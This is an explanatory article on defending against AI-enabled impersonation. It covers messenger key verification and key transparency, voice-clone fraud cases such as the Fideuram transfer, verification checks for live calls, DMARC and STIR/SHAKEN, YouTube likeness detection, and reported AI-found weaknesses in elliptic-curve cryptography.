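All this depends on the server giving Ben the right key. An attacker who controlled the server could hand out his own key, then read and alter the messages as he passed them on. To detect this, Signal turns both people's public keys into a 60-digit safety number. Anna and Ben can compare it, or scan a QR code, when they meet. Lawlor and Lewi's *WhatsApp Key Transparency* describes WhatsApp's equivalent as a hash of both users' public keys, which changes whenever either of them adds a device.

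Signal also puts a notice in the chat when a contact's safety number changes, even if the two people never compared it. The contact has nearly always just bought a phone or reinstalled the app, so users learn to ignore the notice. WhatsApp has long shown these notices only to people who turn them on.

Apple tried to make such warnings rarer. Each device in iMessage has its own keys. An optional feature, Contact Key Verification, adds a signing key for the whole account, which the owner's devices share and use to sign their individual keys. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* explains that two people compare a short code once, and the verification still holds after either buys a new phone. If the account key changes, Messages shows an error in the conversation.

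### Whether people compare the numbers

In *When Signal hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues simulated an attack on 28 computer science students, and 21 failed to compare keys correctly with their partner. In *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues ran a larger test with WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. They told 12 pairs of people that someone might intercept their messages, and asked them to make sure they were really talking to each other. Only 14% of attempts succeeded. They also told a second group, of 24 pairs, that the apps had a procedure for comparing keys and that it was important. This group succeeded in 79% of attempts overall and 96% with Viber.

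So most people can follow the procedure once they know it exists. But finding and completing it took about 11 minutes, according to a later paper by some of the same researchers, and few people will spend that long on each contact. The 2017 study also couldn't establish whether participants understood what the comparison protected them from.

People also make mistakes when they compare key fingerprints. Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017) showed 661 people fingerprints in various formats, including one that was similar but wrong (*Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*). With the best format, 6% of participants missed the wrong fingerprint, and with the worst, 72% did. Scanning a QR code avoids this problem.

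Adam Boynton of the security company Jamf says in TechFinitive's *Signal adds automatic key verification to help prevent Person-in-the-Middle attacks* that "hardly anyone ever used" safety numbers. This is his impression, but the experiments make it plausible. A group chat with 100 members contains 4,950 pairs of people, and WhatsApp considers it infeasible for members of large groups to keep up with the checks.

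### Letting phones check the directory

The major messengers have therefore begun to automate the check with a method called key transparency. WhatsApp introduced it in 2023 and iMessage followed the same year. Meta (2025) then added it to Messenger, and Signal released its version this August. The details differ, but Signal's works roughly like this:

1. When Anna registers or changes her key, the server adds an entry to a log that links her phone number to the new key. It can't delete old entries.
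2. The server hashes the entries, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. Changing any entry would change that final hash.
3. Outside auditors check that each version of the log only adds to the previous one, and then sign the final hash. They sign only one version, so the server can't show Anna one log and Ben another.
4. Ben's phone looks up Anna's entry, recalculates the final hash and checks the auditors' signatures. Because of the pairing, it needs only about 30 other hashes for a log with a billion entries.
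5. Anna's phone regularly looks up her own entry and warns her if the key isn't hers.

The auditors can't tell whether a new entry for Anna is genuine. Her phone has to check for false entries, and Ben's phone has to check again later in case an attacker inserted a false key and then restored the real one. The system therefore detects an attack but may not prevent it. Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm and one of Signal's auditors, calculates that a dishonest server could show different people different logs for at most a week before their apps displayed warnings. Signal's app requires signatures from three auditors, one of which Signal runs.

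Messenger publishes a new version of its key transparency log about every two minutes, with hundreds of thousands of new keys each time, and Apple's log was receiving more than two billion entries a week in 2023. Key transparency would have helped the web of trust, whose key servers accepted a key under any name without telling the name's real owner.

Automatic key verification protects against a dishonest server, but AI impostors don't usually work through one. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* warns that the feature "does not prevent impersonation or account compromise". An impostor who signs up with his own phone number gets a correct entry in the log, and the people he writes to can see a green check mark beside his key.

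Android's Key Verifier is closer to what Anna and Ben need because it links a key to a person in the phone's contact list. Google's *Android System Key Verifier* has both people scan each other's QR codes. It also accepts a screenshot of the code, which is only as trustworthy as the channel it came through. If a thief takes over Anna's number and uses it on another phone, Ben's phone marks her as no longer verified, according to 9to5Google. The tool works on most phones with Android 10 or later, but not on tablets.

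### The Signal account that wasn't Rubio's

The impostor who posed as Marco Rubio in June 2025 didn't need to tamper with any cryptographic keys. According to a State Department cable obtained by CBS News (*"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*), he created a new Signal account and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. He left voicemails for at least two people and sent one person a text message inviting them to talk on Signal. The cable says he probably wanted access to information or accounts. Signal lets users choose any display name, and his looked like an official email address, but the address didn't work, according to an NBC News report cited by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

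Signal's encryption kept anyone else from reading what the ministers wrote to the impostor. Comparing safety numbers with him would have made him more convincing. He could have read out the 60 digits to a minister in Rubio's cloned voice, and they would have matched, because the minister had the right key for the impostor's account. The comparison works only if the minister makes it with the real Rubio, through a channel the impostor doesn't control.

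Impostors have posed as senior U.S. officials by message since at least 2023, according to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). Most of these campaigns begin with a text message and a request to move to an encrypted app, where the impostor can use a new account. The FBI advises people to confirm any new number or account through one they have already confirmed. Apple offers a similar check for iMessage. An official can publish an optional public verification code, and anyone who adds it to the official's contact entry can check the official's key from the first message.

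### The €95 million transfer

*AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) reported in September that fraudsters had taken about €95 million from Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian lender Intesa Sanpaolo. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives a detailed account based on a seizure order from a Milan court.

On 23 February Paolo Molesini, Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender wanted help with an urgent and secret purchase of a foreign bank. The number was not the one Molesini had for Messina, but the familiar tone convinced him.

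Then a lawyer from a large international firm phoned to confirm the deal. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognized the voice, which was an AI clone. The caller followed up with a power of attorney that seemed to bear the signatures of Intesa's leadership, and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead. Meanwhile, Fideuram's head of treasury also got a WhatsApp message, apparently from Fideuram's chief executive, telling him to expect a confidential request from Molesini.

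The first transfer went out the same day, and ten more followed over the next two days. On 25 February a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money told Fideuram the payments looked suspicious. Fideuram got back more than half of the total. About €36 million was missing according to Reuters' sources, or about €39.5 million based on the court's figures.

il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) points out that the fraudsters didn't break into any computer system. WhatsApp's key transparency couldn't have caught them, because the new number had a genuine key of its own. No safety notice would have appeared either, since no existing contact's key had changed.

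When the first message arrived, Molesini's simplest check was to call the number he already had for Messina or write to him in their usual chat. Calling the lawyer's office would have exposed the second fake. The treasury head was in a harder position, because Molesini really had made the request and believed the story, so a call to him would have confirmed it. The treasury head needed to call his own chief executive on a number he already had.

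A signature would also have caught the fraud. Executives in Italy can get certificates for qualified electronic signatures, and the fraudsters couldn't have forged Messina's. But Fideuram would have needed a rule against paying out such sums without a valid signature from a named person, and staff would have had to follow it even when a deal was urgent and secret.

### When the account is real

An impostor can avoid all of these checks by taking over a real account. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, March 2026) warned that Russian intelligence had got into thousands of accounts, especially on Signal. The attackers mostly posed as the app's support staff and asked for codes, or tricked people into scanning a QR code that linked the attackers' device to the account.

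Signal alerts the victim's friends to only one of the two methods. If a thief registers Anna's number on his own phone, Signal creates a new key and her friends see a notice that her safety number has changed. If he links a second device, Signal copies her existing key to it. The safety number stays the same, so even a friend who once compared it in person sees nothing unusual. WhatsApp's equivalent code does change when someone links a device.

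By June, the attackers were also asking for the recovery keys that protect Signal's backups, according to the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026). A backup contains the victim's old conversations, which an attacker could give to a chatbot. The chatbot could then write as Anna and refer to things she and Ben had discussed.

### Four ways to check a live call

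Ben can take his time over a message, but a caller can press him for an answer. Caller ID doesn't help much. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) describes how Sharon Brightwell, an American, got a call in July 2025 that showed her daughter's number and sounded like her daughter. A scammer can fake the number on an incoming call much more easily than he can intercept an outgoing one.

| Check | What it assumes | How it fails |
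|---|---|---|
| A call in a messenger, from a contact whose key Ben has compared | Both people use the app, and only Anna controls her account | A thief has her unlocked phone or has linked a device |
| Calling back on a saved number | The number is still hers and she answers | A thief has taken over her number, or she has no signal |
| A family code word | Everyone remembers it and nobody has revealed it | The impostor tricks a relative into saying it |
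| A question about a shared memory | Only the two of them know the answer | The answer is in a stolen chat or an online photo, or the real person has forgotten it |

A code word can fail against an impostor who passes messages between two people. Suppose he calls Anna's mother pretending to be Anna, and she asks for the code word. He can call Anna at the same time in her mother's cloned voice, ask for the word, and repeat it to her mother. A question about a shared memory has the same weakness. Calling back avoids it because Anna's mother then reaches Anna herself. A messenger call also avoids it, and is the only one of these checks that uses cryptography. The two phones have agreed on keys, so an impostor in the middle would need Anna's secret key.

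The FBI recommends a family code word. It is free and works on any phone, including for a grandparent who doesn't use apps. But the family has to agree on it in person, since a thief could find it in an old chat. People also use it only in a crisis, when they are most likely to forget it or blurt it out. The person who receives the call should ask for the word and never say it first.

Questions about shared memories need no preparation. The best-known case for them is *Ask security questions* (2024) by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin wrote it after the Arup fraud and argued that signatures alone would not solve the problem. Suppose a company requires several people to approve a payment. If they all approve because one colleague has sent a signed request, a thief needs only that colleague's key. The other approvers are there to check that the colleague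 really wants the payment, so they have to talk to that person. Buterin suggests asking about small details, such as a joke someone told at dinner, rather than the name of the restaurant, since somebody may have posted a photo.

A question of this kind stopped an impersonator at Ferrari. In July 2024 an executive got WhatsApp messages and then a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The fraud-prevention company BioCatch notes that the caller had Vigna's southern Italian accent. Bloomberg reported that the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

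Buterin's questions would also have worked for Molesini, who knew the lawyer personally. They would be less reliable for Deborah Del Mastro, because a sobbing "daughter" doesn't have to answer and the man on the phone can refuse to put her back on. Del Mastro needed to reach her real daughter, who was at work, by borrowing another phone or sending her a message. Calling back is therefore the best first step for most people, with a code word as a fallback if the person doesn't answer. But all four checks require the victim to pause long enough to use one, and the scammer held Del Mastro's attention for five hours.

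### Why chats don't carry signatures

The message tags in Signal and WhatsApp let Ben verify that Anna wrote a message, but he can't prove it to anybody else. His phone has the same key as hers, so he could have written the message and created a valid tag himself. Cryptographers call this deniability, and the designers intended it. In 2004, Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Eric Brewer argued that private messages should work like private conversations, which leave no signed record. By contrast, anyone who gets hold of a message signed with PGP can check who signed it, even decades later.

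Deniability offers less protection in practice than in theory. In March 2025, Rubio and other senior US officials accidentally included the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg in a Signal chat about planned strikes in Yemen. Goldberg published the messages, which carried no proof that an outsider could check, but the White House said the chat appeared authentic. Readers and courts usually judge leaked chats by screenshots, testimony and context. As AI makes screenshots and recordings easier to fake, people who deny a real message may be more likely to be believed.

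Mail servers sign outgoing messages so that other servers can catch forgeries. As a side effect, the signatures can still be checked later, as long as the public key is available. After hackers stole the emails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, outsiders could use the signatures to confirm that many of them were genuine. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, objected to this in a 2020 blog post, *Ok Google: please publish your DKIM secret keys*, and asked Google to replace its email keys regularly and publish the old secret ones. Anyone could then forge an old email, so a signature on a stolen one would no longer prove it was genuine, but new mail would still be protected.

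Green argued that the signatures mainly help thieves and blackmailers, who can prove that what they stole is real, and that email users never agreed to sign everything they write. But some leaks expose wrongdoing, and journalists need to know whether the documents are genuine. AI also lets a thief mix stolen emails with convincing fakes, and if the signatures on the genuine ones no longer prove anything, the victim can't use them to show which are which.

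Anna may want her jokes to Ben to stay deniable, but she may also need to prove in public that a statement is hers. A messenger could keep its deniable tags and add a button for signing a single message. The app would have to warn her that the proof would outlast the chat and that Ben could show it to anyone. Facebook Messenger has used a compromise for abuse reports, known as message franking. If Ben reports a message, the company can confirm that Anna sent it, but the data he hands over doesn't prove this to anyone else.

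## What recipients do when a signature is missing

An impostor who can't forge Anna's signature can leave it off. An unsigned voice note in her name plays like any other, so her signatures stop him only if recipients treat a missing one as a warning. Whether they should depends on how often she signs. People mostly don't notice when something is missing, but mail servers can automatically reject unsigned messages.

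### How much a missing signature tells Ben

Suppose Anna's friends receive 10,000 messages in her name, and 100 of them are fakes. The fakes are unsigned because the impostor doesn't have her key. If Anna signs half of her 9,900 genuine messages, the other 4,950 also arrive unsigned. Her friends then have 5,050 unsigned messages, of which 100, or about 2%, are fake.

In general, let f be the share of all messages that are fake, and a the share of genuine messages that arrive with a signature. The unsigned messages consist of all the fakes, f, and the genuine messages without a signature, (1 − f)(1 − a). Therefore

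chance that an unsigned message is fake = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − a))

| Share of genuine messages that arrive signed | If 1% of messages are fake | If 20% of messages are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 20% |
| 50% | 2% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% | 71% |
| 99% | 50% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 99.6% |

The last column could apply to urgent requests for money from an unknown number, which Ben has reason to suspect before he looks for a signature. In both columns, a missing signature multiplies the odds of a fake by 1/(1 − a). That factor is 2 if Anna signs half her messages, 10 if she signs 90%, and 100 if she signs 99%. Because the factor becomes large only when she signs nearly everything, signing most of her messages gives her little protection from unsigned fakes. The messages she does sign are still as easy to verify as anyone else's.

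The formula counts only signatures that arrive. If Anna signs every message but apps strip the signatures from a fifth of them, a is only 80%. Ben also needs the value of a for the kind of message he is looking at. A daughter who has crashed her car may call from a stranger's phone without her key. For such calls, which scammers imitate, a could be close to zero even if she signs everything else.

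Ben also has to know how often the sender signs. He may remember this about a friend, but for a stranger he can only go by how often people in general sign. For photos, a is close to zero because so few carry Content Credentials.

Rejecting every unsigned message would also block some of Anna's genuine ones. If she signs 99% of her messages and 1% of the messages sent in her name are fake, Ben's software would reject 99 real messages for every 100 fakes.

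### What viewers make of labels

Researchers have mostly studied marks that show where a picture came from. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested 595 people in the US and UK, who saw an ordinary mock Twitter feed, then one with details of each picture's origin and edits. The details made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when they showed that a picture combined several images. When the researchers marked a record as incomplete or invalid, some participants disbelieved honest pictures too. They tended to confuse the reliability of the record with the truth of the picture. Everyone saw the ordinary feed first, so the order may explain part of the difference.

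Those participants reacted to a visible notice that something was wrong with a record, but most real feeds show no notice when a photo has no record.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested how people interpret a missing label in a larger experiment. It asked 1,354 people in the US and EU to judge true and false claims in 24 simulated social media posts, each with either a human-made or an AI-generated picture. One group saw no labels, another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI picture, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the pictures.

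Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims illustrated by AI pictures when the pictures had labels, and 82.1% when they didn't. But the people who saw labels also rejected more true claims with AI pictures and believed more false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false, with an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.47 for the group without labels, on a measure where zero means guessing.

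Viewers therefore trusted unlabeled pictures more, without good reason. Psychologists have seen something similar with fact-checking labels. They call it the implied truth effect, because readers assume that a post without a warning has passed a check. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of AI labels on headlines, by Altay and Gilardi, that found no such effect on unlabeled headlines.

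A signature marks a photo as authentic, so the same shortcut should make unsigned photos look less credible. Höltervennhoff and colleagues didn't test this, although they recommend exploring ways to certify genuine content. One of their results suggests that people are poor judges of whether a label is missing. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures, although every AI picture had a label.

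A photo with no visible Content Credentials may also be hard to interpret. Young and colleagues expect platforms to differ in how they treat credentials from less secure devices, and some may hide them. The photo might then have lost its credentials, never had any, or come from a device that the platform doesn't trust. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends following a file from its creation to a dispute over it, and measuring whether reviewers make the right decision with the evidence they would normally have.

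*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) accepts that signed records can raise confidence in verified material without helping people judge the rest. It suggests concentrating on official announcements, election information and payment approvals. The formula supports this choice because a mayor's office or a finance department can make a rule to sign everything and keep to it, which few private people would do.

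### The company name in the browser

For over a decade, the web browsers used by nearly everyone showed a company's name, often in green, next to the web address if the company had bought an extended-validation certificate. Before issuing one, the certificate authority checked that the business legally existed. An impostor's copy of a bank's website could have a valid ordinary certificate, but the browser would not show the bank's name, and customers were supposed to notice that it was missing.

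*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that hid the verified company name in the address bar from some Chrome users and compared their behavior with that of users who could still see it. Most measures didn't differ. Later that year, Chrome and Firefox moved the name from the address bar to a menu that few people open.

An earlier laboratory experiment, *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), is even closer to Anna's problem. Stuart Schechter and colleagues had bank customers log in to their bank's website, and removed its usual security signs one at a time. Nobody withheld a password when the signs of a secure connection disappeared. The bank also showed customers a picture they had chosen, so they could tell that the site was genuine. When the researchers replaced the picture with a maintenance notice, 23 of the 25 people using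 their own accounts still typed in their passwords. A security course at the University of Washington (2019) teaches that users "don't notice the absence of indicators".

Browser makers eventually moved from marking encrypted pages to warning about unencrypted ones. In 2018 Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure", and its developers planned to stop marking encrypted pages as secure. They could do that because most of the web had by then adopted encryption, so the warning was rare enough to be informative. Users also no longer had to notice that a security indicator was missing, which they had failed to do.

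### How a mail server rejects a forgery

Email has gone further, because a server can discard a suspicious message before anyone reads it. The system has three parts.

The first is DKIM, the server signatures that let outsiders confirm the stolen Podesta emails. The mail server at Anna's employer signs each outgoing message and some of its headers. The employer publishes the public key in the settings of its internet domain, where a receiving server looks it up to check the signature.

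The second, SPF, uses a published list instead of signatures. The domain's owner lists the computers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.

Neither check covers the sender address Ben sees. A scammer could put the employer's address at the top of an email and sign it with a key for his own domain, and the signature would be valid. DMARC, the third part, requires the domain in the visible address to match a domain that passed one of the other checks. The domain's owner also publishes an instruction to do nothing about mail that fails, treat it as suspicious, or reject it. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the official specification from the internet standards body IETF, calls this a preference, so the receiving server makes the final decision. *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026)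 describes a new setting that lets owners also give an instruction for mail from subdomains that don't exist, such as ones a scammer made up.

Organizations publish such instructions quickly when required to. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC and move to the "reject" setting. The share of agencies using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). Many organizations don't publish them without a requirement. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organizations in March and found that 60% either had no DMARC record or had one set to take no action.

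The largest mailbox companies then put pressure on senders. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* announced requirements for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. They took effect in February 2024, and Yahoo introduced similar ones. According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, a 65% drop. Gmail at first delayed messages that broke the rules, and it started rejecting more of them outright in November 2025, according to Lilley's *Gmail's enforcement ramps up* (2025).

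Senders also find out which requirement a delayed message failed, through error codes listed in Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Programmers uploaded unverifiable signatures to the Python Package Index for years without such feedback.

The 65% figure measures how many senders comply, not how much fraud the rules prevented. Much of the change probably came from shops and newsletters that corrected their settings. Google requires bulk senders to have a DMARC record, but lets them choose a setting that requests no action against mail that fails the check. Scammers can also register a look-alike domain and authenticate it. Others write from hacked accounts, whose mail passes every check.

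DMARC protects domains rather than individual people. If Anna Kowalska uses Gmail, Google's signature shows that a message came through Google from her address. An impersonator can open a Gmail account whose address has one extra digit, set the display name to "Anna Kowalska", and get equally valid signatures.

### Why signed phone calls help less

The US phone network has a similar system, known as STIR/SHAKEN, which signs the number a call comes from. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, explains how it works in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026):

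1. The caller's phone company creates a short record with the calling number and a grade. An A means that the company knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer. A C means that it can vouch for neither, usually because the call came from another network.
2. The company signs the record and sends it along with the call.
3. The recipient's phone company looks up the public key and checks the signature. It can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as a likely scam.

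The record travels only over internet-based phone networks, so the signature disappears if any part of the route uses older equipment. Debt collectors and other businesses told the FCC that scammers choose such routes on purpose.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) uses data from the hundreds of phone companies that buy its software. In August, 54.8% of the calls they received were signed, the highest share the company has recorded. The share had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025 before it recovered. The analytics company TNS (2026) found that about 85% of the calls that the seven largest US carriers exchange are signed, compared with about 20% for other carriers.

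With 54.8% of calls signed, even if scammers never got signatures, a missing signature would only roughly double the odds that a call is a scam. Many scammers do get signatures, so a missing one is weaker evidence than that. TransNexus classified 1.6% of A-grade calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of B-grade and 7.8% of C-grade calls, so the grade is somewhat informative. But the ten companies with the highest shares of robocalls among their signed calls gave 71% of those calls an A. ZipDX, an industry company, told the FCC that the originating phone company had signed the call in about 65% of investigations into suspected illegal calls.

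Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, made them appear to come from the number of a prominent local political operative who had nothing to do with them. The phone company Lingo Telecom signed the calls with an A. According to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), the regulator fined Kramer $6 million and proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo before settling with the company.

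The system may still have reduced number faking. Large phone companies had to start signing calls in mid-2021, and complaints to the FCC about misleading caller ID fell by 46% between 2020 and 2024, from 53,763 to 29,180. Complaints about calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list fell by only 21%, so a general decline in complaining doesn't explain all of the drop. But people complain only when they suspect a number is fake. Reported losses to imposters rose over the same period, and scammers can call from numbers they control.

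Email does better largely because only someone authorized by a domain's owner can sign for that domain. The receiving server looks for the key under the domain name in the sender's address, so a signature from anyone else won't match. With phone calls, any approved company can sign for any number, so one careless company can undermine the system. Certificate authorities have the same weakness. Another reason is that an email's signature travels inside the message and usually arrives intact, and a few large mailbox companies can refuse unsigned mail.

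Wrongly blocking an email also does less harm than wrongly blocking a call. The sender of a bounced email can fix the settings and try again, but a blocked call might have come from a hospital. In May the FCC proposed that phone companies block unsigned calls that reach them over internet-based networks, with exceptions for emergency services. It also proposed to ban companies from deliberately choosing routes that remove signatures. This would make a missing signature more informative, but it wouldn't prevent a mistake like Lingo's, because Lingo's calls were signed.

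### Rejecting unsigned posts in Anna's name

If Anna published an instruction telling every platform to reject posts in her name that she hadn't signed, it would also block other people called Anna Kowalska. DMARC avoids this problem because each domain has one owner, whose instruction a server can look up. Anna's instruction would have to protect something unique, such as a username, a domain or a phone number, and an impostor could then avoid it by choosing a slightly different one.

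Bluesky's signatures already prevent strangers from adding posts to her account, but not from posting a deepfake of her under their own names.

Even if platforms agreed on a way to recognize posts made in Anna's name, they would also have to preserve her signatures, which most currently strip from photos. Anna would have to sign nearly everything, from every device and app she uses, because the rule would delete any post she forgot to sign. DMARC offers a precaution. A domain owner can start with the "do nothing" setting, receive reports on which messages would have failed, and switch to "reject" once the genuine ones all pass. Similar reports would also alert Anna to impostors.

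A strict rule can harm ordinary users, as Yahoo's did in April 2014. Spammers were sending forged mail to the contacts of people whose Yahoo accounts had been hacked, so Yahoo told other servers to reject any mail from a Yahoo address that failed the checks. Mailing lists resend members' messages from their own servers, often with a footer that breaks the signature. Servers therefore rejected genuine posts by Yahoo users, and some lists removed subscribers whose servers kept returning the mail. Many lists had to start replacing the sender's address with their own.

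Social media has far more of these cases, because people quote each other, post screenshots, write parodies and film public events. A rule that required Anna's signature on every video of her would let her block real footage she disliked. And if she lost her key, she couldn't post videos of herself until she replaced it.

### Matching a face instead of checking a signature

YouTube searches the video itself for the impersonated person's face. To use its likeness detection, Anna provides an ID and a video selfie. Software then compares new uploads with her face and shows her possible matches, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Likeness detection*. She reviews them and can ask YouTube to remove any that AI has altered.

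Since August a successful claim can also block a video. The uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds and doesn't receive a strike, the penalty that can eventually close a channel (Rijo, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, 2026). In September YouTube announced voice matching to make face matches more accurate (Macdonald, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, 2026). Diab announced on 4 December that YouTube can also detect AI imitations of singers' voices (*How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, 2026).

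| | Signature check | Likeness detection |
|---|---|---|
| What Anna must do | Sign what she publishes | Enrol once, then review matches |
| What the check establishes | Whether her key signed this file | Whether the file probably shows her face |
| Fakes posted from a stranger's account | No help unless viewers expect her signature | Can find them |
| Genuine video by someone else | Can't identify it as genuine | May flag it along with the fakes |
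| Where it works | Anywhere the signature survives | On the platform that runs it |

Matching fills the gap that signatures leave, because nobody has to notice that a signature is missing. It also works for people who have never signed anything. But the platform has to store a biometric template of each person's face, and matches are probabilistic. A lookalike or an actor could trigger one, and somebody still has to decide whether a video is a deepfake, a parody or a real recording. Matching also doesn't protect against impersonation in a live phone call or a private chat, where no platform examines the content. Enrolling on YouTube would not have made the call to Deborah Del Mastro, which imitated her daughter, any less convincing.

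The two methods could work together. If Anna signed her own videos, YouTube could leave them out of her list of possible fakes, and she would have fewer matches to review.

### Disowning a genuine recording

Fakes also make it easier to deny something real. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that recordings of Elon Musk talking about the company's self-driving software were authentic, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge found the argument "deeply troubling". Lawyers Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron had earlier used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain from public awareness of deepfakes.

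In experiments published in 2025, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno presented more than 15,000 American adults with a scandal involving a politician, either in text or on video. Some participants then read a false claim by the politician that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support among participants who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had watched a video of it. The researchers collected their data before realistic AI video was common, so video evidence may no longer prevent such claims from working.

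Signatures could give liars a better excuse, so a journalist should ask what share of statements of the same kind the speaker signs. Suppose a mayor who signs 99% of her public statements disowns a genuine recording of an insult because it has no signature. If 1% of recordings are fake, setting a to 99% in the formula gives about a 50% chance that this one is fake. But she doesn't sign unguarded remarks, so a should be zero, and the missing signature leaves the chance of a fake at 1%.

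She can't easily disown something she signed, though she could still say that a thief had her key or that her AI agent signed it. Private chats don't help, because the major messengers deliberately give the recipient no proof he could show to others. The best evidence against a false denial comes from someone else's device. A phone that signs its recordings can show that a microphone captured the insult at a certain time, and a second recording by another person in the room would be even harder to explain away.

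## What AI-found weaknesses in elliptic curves mean for personal keys

Checking Anna's signature is useful only if nobody else could have made it. For most personal keys, that depends on the difficulty of a single mathematical problem, which until recently seemed solvable only by a large quantum computer. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Neither company has named the algorithms, but most of the evidence points to the 256-bit elliptic curves behind passkeys, messengers and many other personal keys. Officials see no immediate threat to the public, but replacing the keys will take years, and some kinds are much harder to replace than others.

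### The problem that protects a signing key

Anna's public key is the point A = aB, where a is her signing key and B is a fixed public point. To compute A, her phone doubles B to get 2B, doubles that to get 4B, and so on, then adds the results it needs. To get 13B, for example, it adds 8B, 4B and B. Even when a is 256 bits long, this takes at most about 510 steps, far fewer than adding B to itself one step at a time.

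Working backward from A to a is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The best general method in the published literature relies on coincidence. An attacker picks random numbers u and v, calculates uB + vA, and repeats this with new numbers until two different choices give the same point:

uB + vA = u′B + v′A

Because A = aB, it follows that u + va = u′ + v′a, and therefore

a = (u − u′) / (v′ − v)

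with the arithmetic wrapping around at a fixed prime. A 256-bit curve has about 2^256 points, and a coincidence becomes likely after roughly the square root of that number. This is where the estimate of 2^128 steps for Ed25519 comes from, and it holds only as long as nobody finds a faster method.

Someone who learns Anna's private key, a, can sign as her. The forged signatures pass every check because they are exactly what her own phone would produce. The flaw in Estonia's ID cards was narrower, and better-made keys fixed it. If the weakness is in the curve itself, a new key on the same curve is no safer than the old one.

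### Which personal keys use these curves

Two 256-bit curves dominate. P-256 is an American government standard, and Curve25519 is the curve behind Ed25519 signatures and the key agreement in Signal.

| Where Anna has a key | Usual curve | Who can get her public key |
|---|---|---|
| Passkeys | P-256 | The website she logs in to |
| Signal and WhatsApp | Curve25519 | People who can start a chat with her |
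| iMessage | P-256 | People who can message her |
| Content Credentials on a phone's photos | Often P-256 | Anyone who has the signed file |
| Government identity wallet | Usually P-256 | Organizations she shows her ID to |
| Newer PGP keys and programmers' login keys | Often Ed25519 | Often everyone |

Estonia's cards are an exception because the update that fixed them moved their keys to P-384, a larger curve on which the coincidence method needs about 2^192 tries.

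Keeping a public key secret is a weak defense. Petersson (2026) points out in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* that websites may copy passkeys' public keys into backups and logs. With ECDSA, the usual signature scheme on P-256, anyone who has one signature and its message can also work out a short list of possible public keys.

### What happened between July and December

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard that should resist quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards, had put HAWK through two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The person supervising it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped the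 AI agents organize their work.

The attack reduced the work needed to recover a signing key for the smallest version of HAWK from an estimated 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended. No product uses HAWK. Outsiders could easily confirm the result because, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

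On 1 December, Anthropic released results about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography in the Go programming language, described the results as completely theoretical in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's work and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

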